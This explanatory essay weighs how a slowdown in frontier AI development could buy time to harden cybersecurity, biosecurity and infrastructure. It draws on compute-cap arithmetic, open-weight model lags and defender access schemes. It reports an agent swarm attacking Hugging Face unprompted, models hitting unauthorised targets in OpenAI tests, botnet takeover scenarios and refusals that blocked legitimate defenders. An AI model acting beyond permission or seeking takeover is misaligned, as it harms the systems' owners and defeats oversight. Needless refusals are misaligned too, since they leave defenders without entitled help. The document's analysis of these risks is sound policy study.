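# Hardening biosecurity, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure during an AI development delay

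## The proposal to use a delay for building defences

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As these models have become better at finding flaws in software and helping with biology, researchers, company heads and campaigners have proposed slowing their development. Some want a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Others want developers to agree on a slower pace, and others want a full pause. Any of these would produce a delay, a period in which frontier capabilities grow more slowly than they otherwise would. Resumption is the point at which growth returns to full speed.

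Computing power is a natural target for limits because training a frontier model takes large data centres that inspectors can find and count. But a fixed cap becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep improving their training methods and so get more capability from the same computing power. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability gained per unit of computing power, and effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubled every year, a developer who obeyed a fixed cap would have eight times as much effective compute after three years. Lawmakers could keep lowering the limit (a ratcheting cap), but it would then apply to smaller and smaller developers. A cap can therefore delay AI development, which leaves the question of how to use the delay.

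One way to use a delay is to make AI itself safer. This includes alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions, as well as methods for looking inside models and testing them. The other is hardening, which means making possible targets harder to damage or quicker to recover, whoever attacks them. For example, suppliers could check DNA orders before making the DNA, software makers could fix flaws in their programs, and water and power companies could prepare to keep running during an attack.

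Alignment work and hardening cannot replace each other. A well-aligned model from a careful developer does not stop a criminal who uses a different model with its safeguards removed. Hardening, such as ensuring that staff can run a water plant by hand, does not make AI models more honest. Hardening also has to deal with both people who misuse AI and AI systems that attack on their own. A person still has to buy materials and avoid arrest, but an AI system may not have those limits, so a defence that works against a person may fail against an AI system.

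### Reducing harm without changing the AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a framework for this second use of time. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, meaning how widely the capability has spread. For example, two countries might have the same models available to the same people on the same terms, but a cyberattack on the grid leaves a city dark for a month in one, while the operator in the other restores power in a day. The difference in harm comes entirely from adaptation. The paper compares this with climate policy, where cutting emissions is a separate job from building for a warmer climate.

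Their framework follows harm along a chain of five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. One of their examples is a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure, which here can be an electricity grid:

- **Development.** A company trains a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.
- **Diffusion.** That model, or an equivalent one, becomes available to a terrorist group.
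- **Use.** The group uses it to attack the grid's computers.
- **Initial harm.** The attack succeeds and the grid goes offline.
- **Impact.** Hospitals and other services lose power, and people die.

Measures aimed at development and diffusion, which Bernardi and colleagues call capability-modifying, change the AI or who can get it. A developer might decide not to train the model, or might release it in stages. Compute caps and pauses are also capability-modifying. Adaptation targets later steps on the way to harm, and it takes three forms. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance through international agreements to track and prosecute cyberterrorists. Defence lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, for instance by finding and patching flaws first. Remedy limits the harm once the grid is down, with backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting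 supply.

A delay and a hardening programme fit together easily in this scheme. The delay holds back development, and perhaps diffusion, while the hardening acts on the later steps and remains in place when development resumes. Bernardi and colleagues do not establish how much protection it would provide by then. They make no claim about the merits of the measures they list, and they compare harm at one fixed level of capability, which would rise once development resumed.

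They also describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, finds and assesses possible responses, carries them out and measures whether they work. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep doing this. The cycle can start before a threat arrives. For example, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. Carrying out the responses may be slower. The authors point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. They attribute such failures to poor shared understanding, weak institutions and a lack of international coordination, and a delay does not by itself fix any of these.

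### Proposals that would spend the time on defences

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, directly links a delay to defence in *d/acc* (2025). The title refers to speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Critics had told him that this approach was fine if strong AI was fifty years away, but that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that. In that case, they argued, someone would also have to slow the dangerous technology down.

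Buterin's first choice is legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over during a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure their machines. If that proved too weak, he would support what he calls a soft pause, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period. Makers of industrial AI hardware would build in a chip that needs new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Because the signatures would not be specific to any device, the bodies could not keep one country's machines running while stopping everyone else's. Consumer computers would be exempt. Until warning signs appeared, the system would go unused and place little burden on developers.

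He acknowledges that the pause is a stopgap, because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. He therefore wants "something more stable to buy time for", and proposes defences for computers, against engineered disease and against manipulation. He matches these to three ways in which an AI system might take over the world. It is harder to tell whether these defences would hold against a superintelligence than whether they would stop a criminal. He also expects one year of work in "wartime mode" to be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no evidence for that ratio, although much of the case for so short a pause depends on it.

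In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues against a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious people by controlling chips, model files and safeguards. She objects that although the best models keep getting more expensive to train, the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of capability, so a permanent ban would have to cover more people and more machines every year.

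Defenders get an adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During the buffer, they know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner says a capability that first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She suggests using the buffer for training infrastructure operators, planning recovery from large cyberattacks, screening DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and improving disease monitoring. She presents the list as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Much of it does not need AI. She judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

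Toner names two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can keep new models private for longer, which delays its end, and better forecasting of specific dangerous capabilities can start it earlier. Capping the largest training runs instead postpones capabilities that no model has shown yet, but it does little to stop others from reproducing existing capabilities with less computing power than the cap allows. Unlike Buterin, Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control. Even for misuse, she is pessimistic about adapting if several new threats arrive within a few years.

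### Proposals that would spend the time on safer AI

The best-known call for a slowdown came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for one because AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

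His plan has three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the second step would need an antitrust exemption from the US government. It also reports that he compared a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, and thought such a limit was just about possible.

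Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and he would use it mainly for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his other uses as operational excellence, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), and testing and evaluation. He would also allow time for public deliberation about how society uses the technology. The technical work all takes place inside AI companies or concerns their models, and none of it is on the computers that a botnet would hijack.

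He also thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He therefore saw no good use for the extra time. That is a reasonable point about alignment research, but it does not apply to hardening, since an electricity company could have rehearsed a restart in 2023 without a capable AI model.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he still asks for a slower pace. He outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems building their successors, and pacing of the frontier. He also expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others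 build carelessly or use maliciously. This is a reason to have good models available, but he does not present it as a plan for using the months that a slower pace would gain.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says that making the risk very small requires "many years of slowdown". The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. He offers two models for the deal, the project's own Plan A and Plan S, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then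 negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Lifland wants the delay to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. He and Amodei therefore disagree about its length mostly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Neither they nor Buterin and Toner base the length on how long it takes to secure a hospital network or build up vaccine capacity. A slowdown of many years would leave far more time for that work than one of 12 months, but only as a by-product.

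### Pacing in December 2026

Developers have committed to much less slowing. Anthropic has put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, that the company wants to improve security and alignment, and that it will extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough. The security in question is Anthropic's own. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points to the company's October share prospectus, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the new model's weights, the files that contain it, from theft. This protection helps outside defenders somewhat, because a theft would cut an adaptation buffer short, but it does not repair anything outside the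 company.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", since US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate he considers slightly low. Amodei is measuring the effect on a company's position against its rivals, which may be large, but the date the capability arrives matters more to defenders, and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. That research is also speeding up. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

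Amodei's other measure is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. He wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days initially, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how much each version would delay two milestones if the rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress. He stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

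| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original training date and the new one, and that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. Embedded evaluators could help, and Anthropic has begun working with them, but the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that AI companies are giving them less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. In *AI #196*, he reports that OpenAI has proposed tracking the pace of progress using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

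Support inside the industry is broad. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counted about 1,337 signatures on a statement in which AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Governments have been less supportive. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Since then, the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China and published an accord that, according to Amodei, advocates measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

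## How many years a delay gives defenders

A two-year freeze on training compute would give defenders less than two extra years, because better methods would keep making models more capable, though more slowly. The time gained depends on how much of AI progress comes from more compute rather than better methods. A freeze would also do nothing about models people have already downloaded.

### Working out the delay

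Effective compute is the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year and that efficiency grows roughly 2x to 6x. If efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows about 5 × 3 = 15x a year.

Suppose a dangerous capability, such as attacking a power grid without human help, needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one. If compute and efficiency both keep growing, effective compute rises 15-fold a year and the capability arrives in log 1,000 / log 15 years, or about 2.6. If a cap freezes compute at today's level, only efficiency grows, at threefold a year, and the capability takes log 1,000 / log 3 years, or about 6.3, which gives defenders about 3.7 more years.

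If efficiency grows 6x a year, the capability arrives in about 2.0 years without a cap and 3.9 years with one. Faster efficiency growth makes the capability arrive sooner and also halves the delay the cap provides, from 3.7 years to 1.8.

| Efficiency growth per year | Years until the capability, compute growing 5x a year | Years until the capability, compute frozen | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
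| 2x | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 3x | 2.6 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 6x | 2.0 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 10x | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

These gains assume that the freeze lasts until the capability would have arrived. A freeze that ends earlier delays the capability by less than the length of the freeze. One year of frozen compute leaves developers a factor of 5 behind where they would have been, and at a growth rate of 15x a year they need about seven months to make that up. A two-year freeze therefore delays the capability by about 14 months, or by about 11 months if efficiency grows 6x a year. These estimates assume that growth resumes at its old rate, but developers with a stock of unused chips might catch up faster.

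The time gained also depends on how far off the capability is. If it needs only 10 times today's effective compute, freezing compute until it arrives gives defenders about 1.2 extra years when efficiency grows 3x a year, and about seven months when it grows 6x. A freeze therefore gives defenders the least extra time against the capabilities that are closest.

Lawmakers could try to hold effective compute constant by lowering a cap on training compute as fast as efficiency rises. The cap would have to fall to a third of its previous level each year if efficiency triples annually, or to a sixth if efficiency rises sixfold. After three years, it would be 1/27 of its starting level at the slower rate or 1/216 at the faster one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, though it labels the figure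 speculative. A cap that started there would drop below the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, within three years at the slower rate or two at the faster one.

Enforcement becomes harder as the limit falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 high-end H100 chips to train in 2022. If the computing needed falls 3x a year, a developer could match that model with about 1,000 chips in 2024. The same amount of computing also becomes about 1.3x cheaper each year. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters over time, or monitor a great many from the start.

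### How fast efficiency is growing

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know poorly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, or roughly 3x to 4x progress a year. Several newer estimates are higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single capability score and models it as C = k log F + b, where C is the score, F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with one set of methods, was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Estimates of this factor ranged from 1 to 50,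 largely because k differed so much between the Llama families.

In the same study, frontier scores were rising by about 0.55 units a year, and the researchers estimate that better methods alone would raise them by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. Freezing compute would then make any given improvement take about 1.8 times as long, close to the 1.9 times in the worked example with efficiency growing 6x a year. But their range for progress at fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a freeze could make an improvement take anywhere from about 1.1 to 5.5 times as long.

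Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and finds error bars ranging from 1.1x to 300x a year. Its best guess is 10x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, including gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds 3x a year to the 3x from pretraining, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for it. The time gained in the worked example falls from seven years at the 2x end of Epoch AI's interval to six months at the 50x end.

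One reply is that a compute cap would also slow efficiency gains, because they depend on compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this with experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. With 10¹⁵ operations, the transformer was 6.3x more efficient than the LSTM. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26x more efficient. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives an advantage of over 20,000x. Training compute was growing about 4x a year over the period, so much of the efficiency gain that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas may have come from running a few ideas at larger scale.

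If that is right, the frozen-compute figures above are too short. If a freeze cut efficiency growth from 3x to 2x a year, the capability would take about 10 years instead of 6.3. A ratcheting cap could also fall more slowly, because methods that work best at large scale would help less under a low limit. Researchers would also have trouble testing new methods. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

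The experimental evidence is thin, however. The largest runs used 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000x figure extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the transformer's gain at only 10x to 50x at large scale, though it also supports the view that some methods help much only at large scale. Epoch AI adds that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better training data is the more likely explanation. Under a cap, developers could keep improving data and run any number of experiments below the limit, with AI systems doing more of the research. Defenders choosing a planning date would be safer using the 6x row than hoping that a freeze also slows efficiency.

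### Capabilities that already exist

The calculation so far covers capabilities that no model has yet. In Toner's terms, a policy has a frontier target if it is aimed at the best models of the day, and a fixed-capability target if it is aimed at a particular ability, whoever has it. Export controls on chips can help with a frontier target, because the largest training clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of chips. But they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, and a machine that small may eventually be enough to produce the ability that a fixed-capability policy is aimed at.

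Developers who are catching up tend to need less compute than the first to reach a capability, because they know the result is possible and can use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. Distillation gives more developers capabilities that frontier models already have, without advancing the frontier.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any developer had used to reach each of several test scores between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a median of 16x a year, and the 60x in the title comes from a weighted average. The paper forecast a 20x fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the method's detailed results ran from about 1x to more than 19,000x, that newer models may do better on tests than in real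 work, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. The same commenter still thought that 3x a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress, and predicted a fall of about 13x over a year for one score level.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 on its capabilities index. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released less than six months later, scored 148 with less than a tenth of the estimated training compute. A cap set at GPT-5's level would not have affected Kimi K2.5.

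Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it, and its developer cannot recall it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards, share copies and run it where nobody can monitor them. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a fair measure of how long an adaptation buffer lasts.

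Across all its tests, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. In cyberattack tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. The methods differ, so these figures do not establish that the lag is still shrinking.

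Other tests found larger gaps. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested models on exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, and that the newer Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show.

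The gap was narrower in simulated break-ins run by the testing company Vals. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that a restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 percent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 percent. In the harder of the two scenarios, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model 21. An attempt with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

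A reasonable estimate is that defenders have about half a year against ordinary intrusion work, and they may have longer against the most difficult exploits. UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April, and that they support no conclusions about other fields. The lag for biology could therefore be different.

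A compute cap could even shorten the buffer. If the cap were frozen at the leader's level, a developer that had a tenth as much compute and increased it 5x a year would reach the cap in about 17 months. The leader would then be ahead only in methods and data, so a new capability might spread sooner after its first demonstration.

Models also become more useful to attackers after training ends. The Decoder reports that, in tests by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete cyber tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours when it was allowed to process two million tokens (pieces of text), and 10.5 hours when it was allowed ten million. A limit on training compute does not restrict how long anyone runs a finished model.

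Better tools and post-training add to this. In the estimates that Epoch AI collected, a single post-training improvement usually helps a model as much as 5x to 30x more training compute would. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The hardware is also accessible. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

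### Separate clocks for present and future threats

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They urged organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster and replace unsupported software.

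CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* interprets the Five Eyes statement as a forecast that advanced hacking models will become broadly available within the year. The text on the NSA's website contains no such date and gives no evidence for its timeline. The measured lag of open-weight models supports the claim better than anything in the statement. A former intelligence official writes in The Cipher Brief that a defence plan written to last three years could therefore be out of date before its first review. He also notes that outside experts did not consider the threat wholly new.

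*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical software flaws in October that people were calling "Black October". Epoch AI reported that month that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Disclosed flaws have not necessarily been used in attacks, and Lambert thinks the strain on security teams partly reflects a large repair effort.

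How much time defenders have therefore depends on whether downloadable models can already support the attack. If they can, a training cap adds no time, and the outcome depends on how fast attackers adopt the models and how fast defenders finish their repairs. If the capability exists only in closed models, defenders have the adaptation buffer, the period before the capability becomes widely available, which is currently about half a year for much of cybersecurity. A cap would lengthen that buffer only if it were low enough to stop the developers who are catching up.

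A cap can gain years only against capabilities that no model has yet. If a defence against the capability in the worked example takes four years to build and efficiency grows 3x a year, the defence would be almost a year and a half late without a cap and over two years early with a freeze. If efficiency grows 6x a year, it would be two years late without a cap and nearly two months late even with a freeze, so defenders would rely on the buffer to cover the difference.

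## Whether a delay also slows the defenders

The worked example treats the time needed to build a defence as fixed. But if defenders use AI to do the work, slower AI progress could also slow defence. For example, a model that can find flaws in a web browser is useful to both attackers and the browser's engineers, and a cap that postpones the model delays access for both groups.

### Newer models against older ones

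This objection is strongest if defenders get every new model first. Toner has heard people argue that GPT-6 could protect computers from attackers using GPT-5, or that Claude 5 could help scientists develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. On this view, defenders would be safe as long as they stayed one model ahead. A freeze could end that lead by letting trailing developers catch up.

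Newer models find flaws that people and earlier tools had missed. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for vulnerability research, found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), a customer says the earlier GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that older models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose that example, and neither case shows how many of the same flaws an older model would have found with a longer search.

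Toner says that using newer models against older ones can work to some extent in some cases, so it should be one part of a defence plan. But attackers can choose poorly defended targets, where they do not need the best model, and a stronger model does not protect a company that has not installed last year's security updates. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that "even capable mid-tier systems" give attackers a meaningful advantage.

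A delay does not slow the defences on Toner's list that need no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment, and it gives people more time to work on them. For defences that do use AI, she recommends designing products that can take advantage of later models. A security team could build and test such a product during a delay, then put a stronger model into it when AI development resumes.

### Capping training without limiting use

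A cap on training does not stop anyone from running existing models. Defenders could spend years searching important software for vulnerabilities with GPT-6 Cyber, perhaps using chips that would otherwise have gone to larger training runs. The Lyptus Research tests showed that longer searches can also make up for some of the model progress lost to a delay.

Defenders have also been unable to use much of what existing models can do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates because AI companies were trying to keep the same abilities from criminals. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent, or 2.0 percent with the reduced safeguards available to approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.6 Sol further, completed 95 percent.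 Lawmakers writing a cap would have to decide whether such training counts towards it. If it did, defenders could lose a large improvement that does not require a bigger base model.

Limiting the use of computing power would slow defenders much more. Buterin's soft pause would leave them at most a tenth of the hardware unless they had an exemption, while a criminal running a small downloaded model on a home computer could continue as before. The case for such a limit is stronger against AI systems that attack on their own, since running many agents takes a lot of hardware.

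### When more searching helps the defender

Under a training cap, both attackers and defenders can keep running existing AI models, so the result depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides spend more. One of the paper's models covers zero-days, software flaws that attackers know about but the software's maker does not.

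Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the two search independently, the expected number of zero-days the attacker ends up with is:

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed. The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides put in the same effort.

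| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides put in more effort, the attacker benefits at first because the two mostly find different flaws. Later the defender benefits, having found so many of the flaws that few are known only to the attacker. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs two units of effort if the defender has put in five, but ten if the defender has put in nine. Once the defender has put in more than nine, no amount of effort is enough.

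Garfinkel and Dafoe do not discuss pauses, but under their model the timing of one would matter. If both sides stopped searching after five units of effort each, the attacker would have the most zero-days it can have when effort is equal. Stopping after one unit would prevent that rise, but the defender would never cover every flaw. A training cap does not stop the search at either point, because effort means total searching over a period, and both sides can keep searching with the AI models they already have. A strict limit on the use of AI models could stop the search partway.

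The benefit of continuing depends on what existing models can find. Suppose they can find only six of the ten flaws, however long they run. Defenders could use the delay to find and repair all six. When development resumed and stronger models arrived, only four flaws would be left, and the attacker's best result under equal effort would be 1 zero-day instead of 2.5. But if programmers added six new flaws during the delay, the total would return to ten and the gain would be lost.

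The model assumes that no new flaws appear, which is its least realistic assumption for software that changes every week. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that more overlap favours the defender, and they think automated tools might produce more overlap than human researchers do. If attackers and defenders were using similar models under a cap, they might find many of the same flaws, so losing the lead over attackers could matter less than the objection suggests. Nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so nobody can tell where its defenders are on the model's curve. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 serious flaws in a single operating system kernel, which suggests that the kernel's defenders were far from finding them all.

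Some kinds of defence may never reach the later stage, where growth on both sides favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in missile numbers on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. If each defensive missile has a 50 percent chance of stopping the one it is aimed at, ten missiles on each side let five through on average, and a hundred on each side let fifty through. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result for software gives no reason to expect that scaling up both sides would eventually favour defenders in biology.

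### Giving defenders stronger models first

Defenders do better if they can search more than attackers. In the ten-flaw example, if the defender has eight units of effort and the attacker has five, the attacker gets one zero-day. If those amounts are reversed, the attacker gets four.

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) use the term "differential access" for creating this kind of gap by shaping who can use advanced AI for cybersecurity. The strategy involves keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers and actively helping defenders use them. But restricting access means that useful models reach everyone else later and that outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claims about a model they have no access to.

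Developers differ in how widely they share their cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April through a partnership called Project Glasswing, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the programme checks the user as well as the request because the same request, to find vulnerabilities in "my code", can come from someone who wants to repair the code or someone who wants to break into a system that runs it. Approved users get fewer refusals but still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*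 (2026) reports that individuals verify their identity online and companies apply through an OpenAI representative. OpenAI may restrict the more permissive models where it cannot see who is using them or why.

The programme later became part of a larger one called Daybreak. Its Blue tier offers general-purpose models for ordinary defensive work, and its Red tier offers specialised models for research that includes building working attacks. Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group of Red customers in November, and that Google and Anthropic also run access schemes for defenders.

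These models can cause harm even when the user is honest. OpenAI gave its models difficult security tasks surrounded by easy targets that they had no permission to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of those targets in 5.51 percent of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07 percent. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations from GPT-6 Cyber. On this measure the newer model is much safer for defenders to use. Postponing new models would make defenders wait longer for such improvements, although better training of an existing model might achieve some of them.

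The US government has its own version of early access under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Press accounts disagree about the order's 30-day window. *Trump Signs Scaled Back AI Executive Order Setting 30 Day Voluntary* places the government's review 30 days before public deployment. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes the same difference.

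The window is voluntary. Section 3 of the order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework and rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The 30-day deadlines elsewhere in the order apply to agencies. LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

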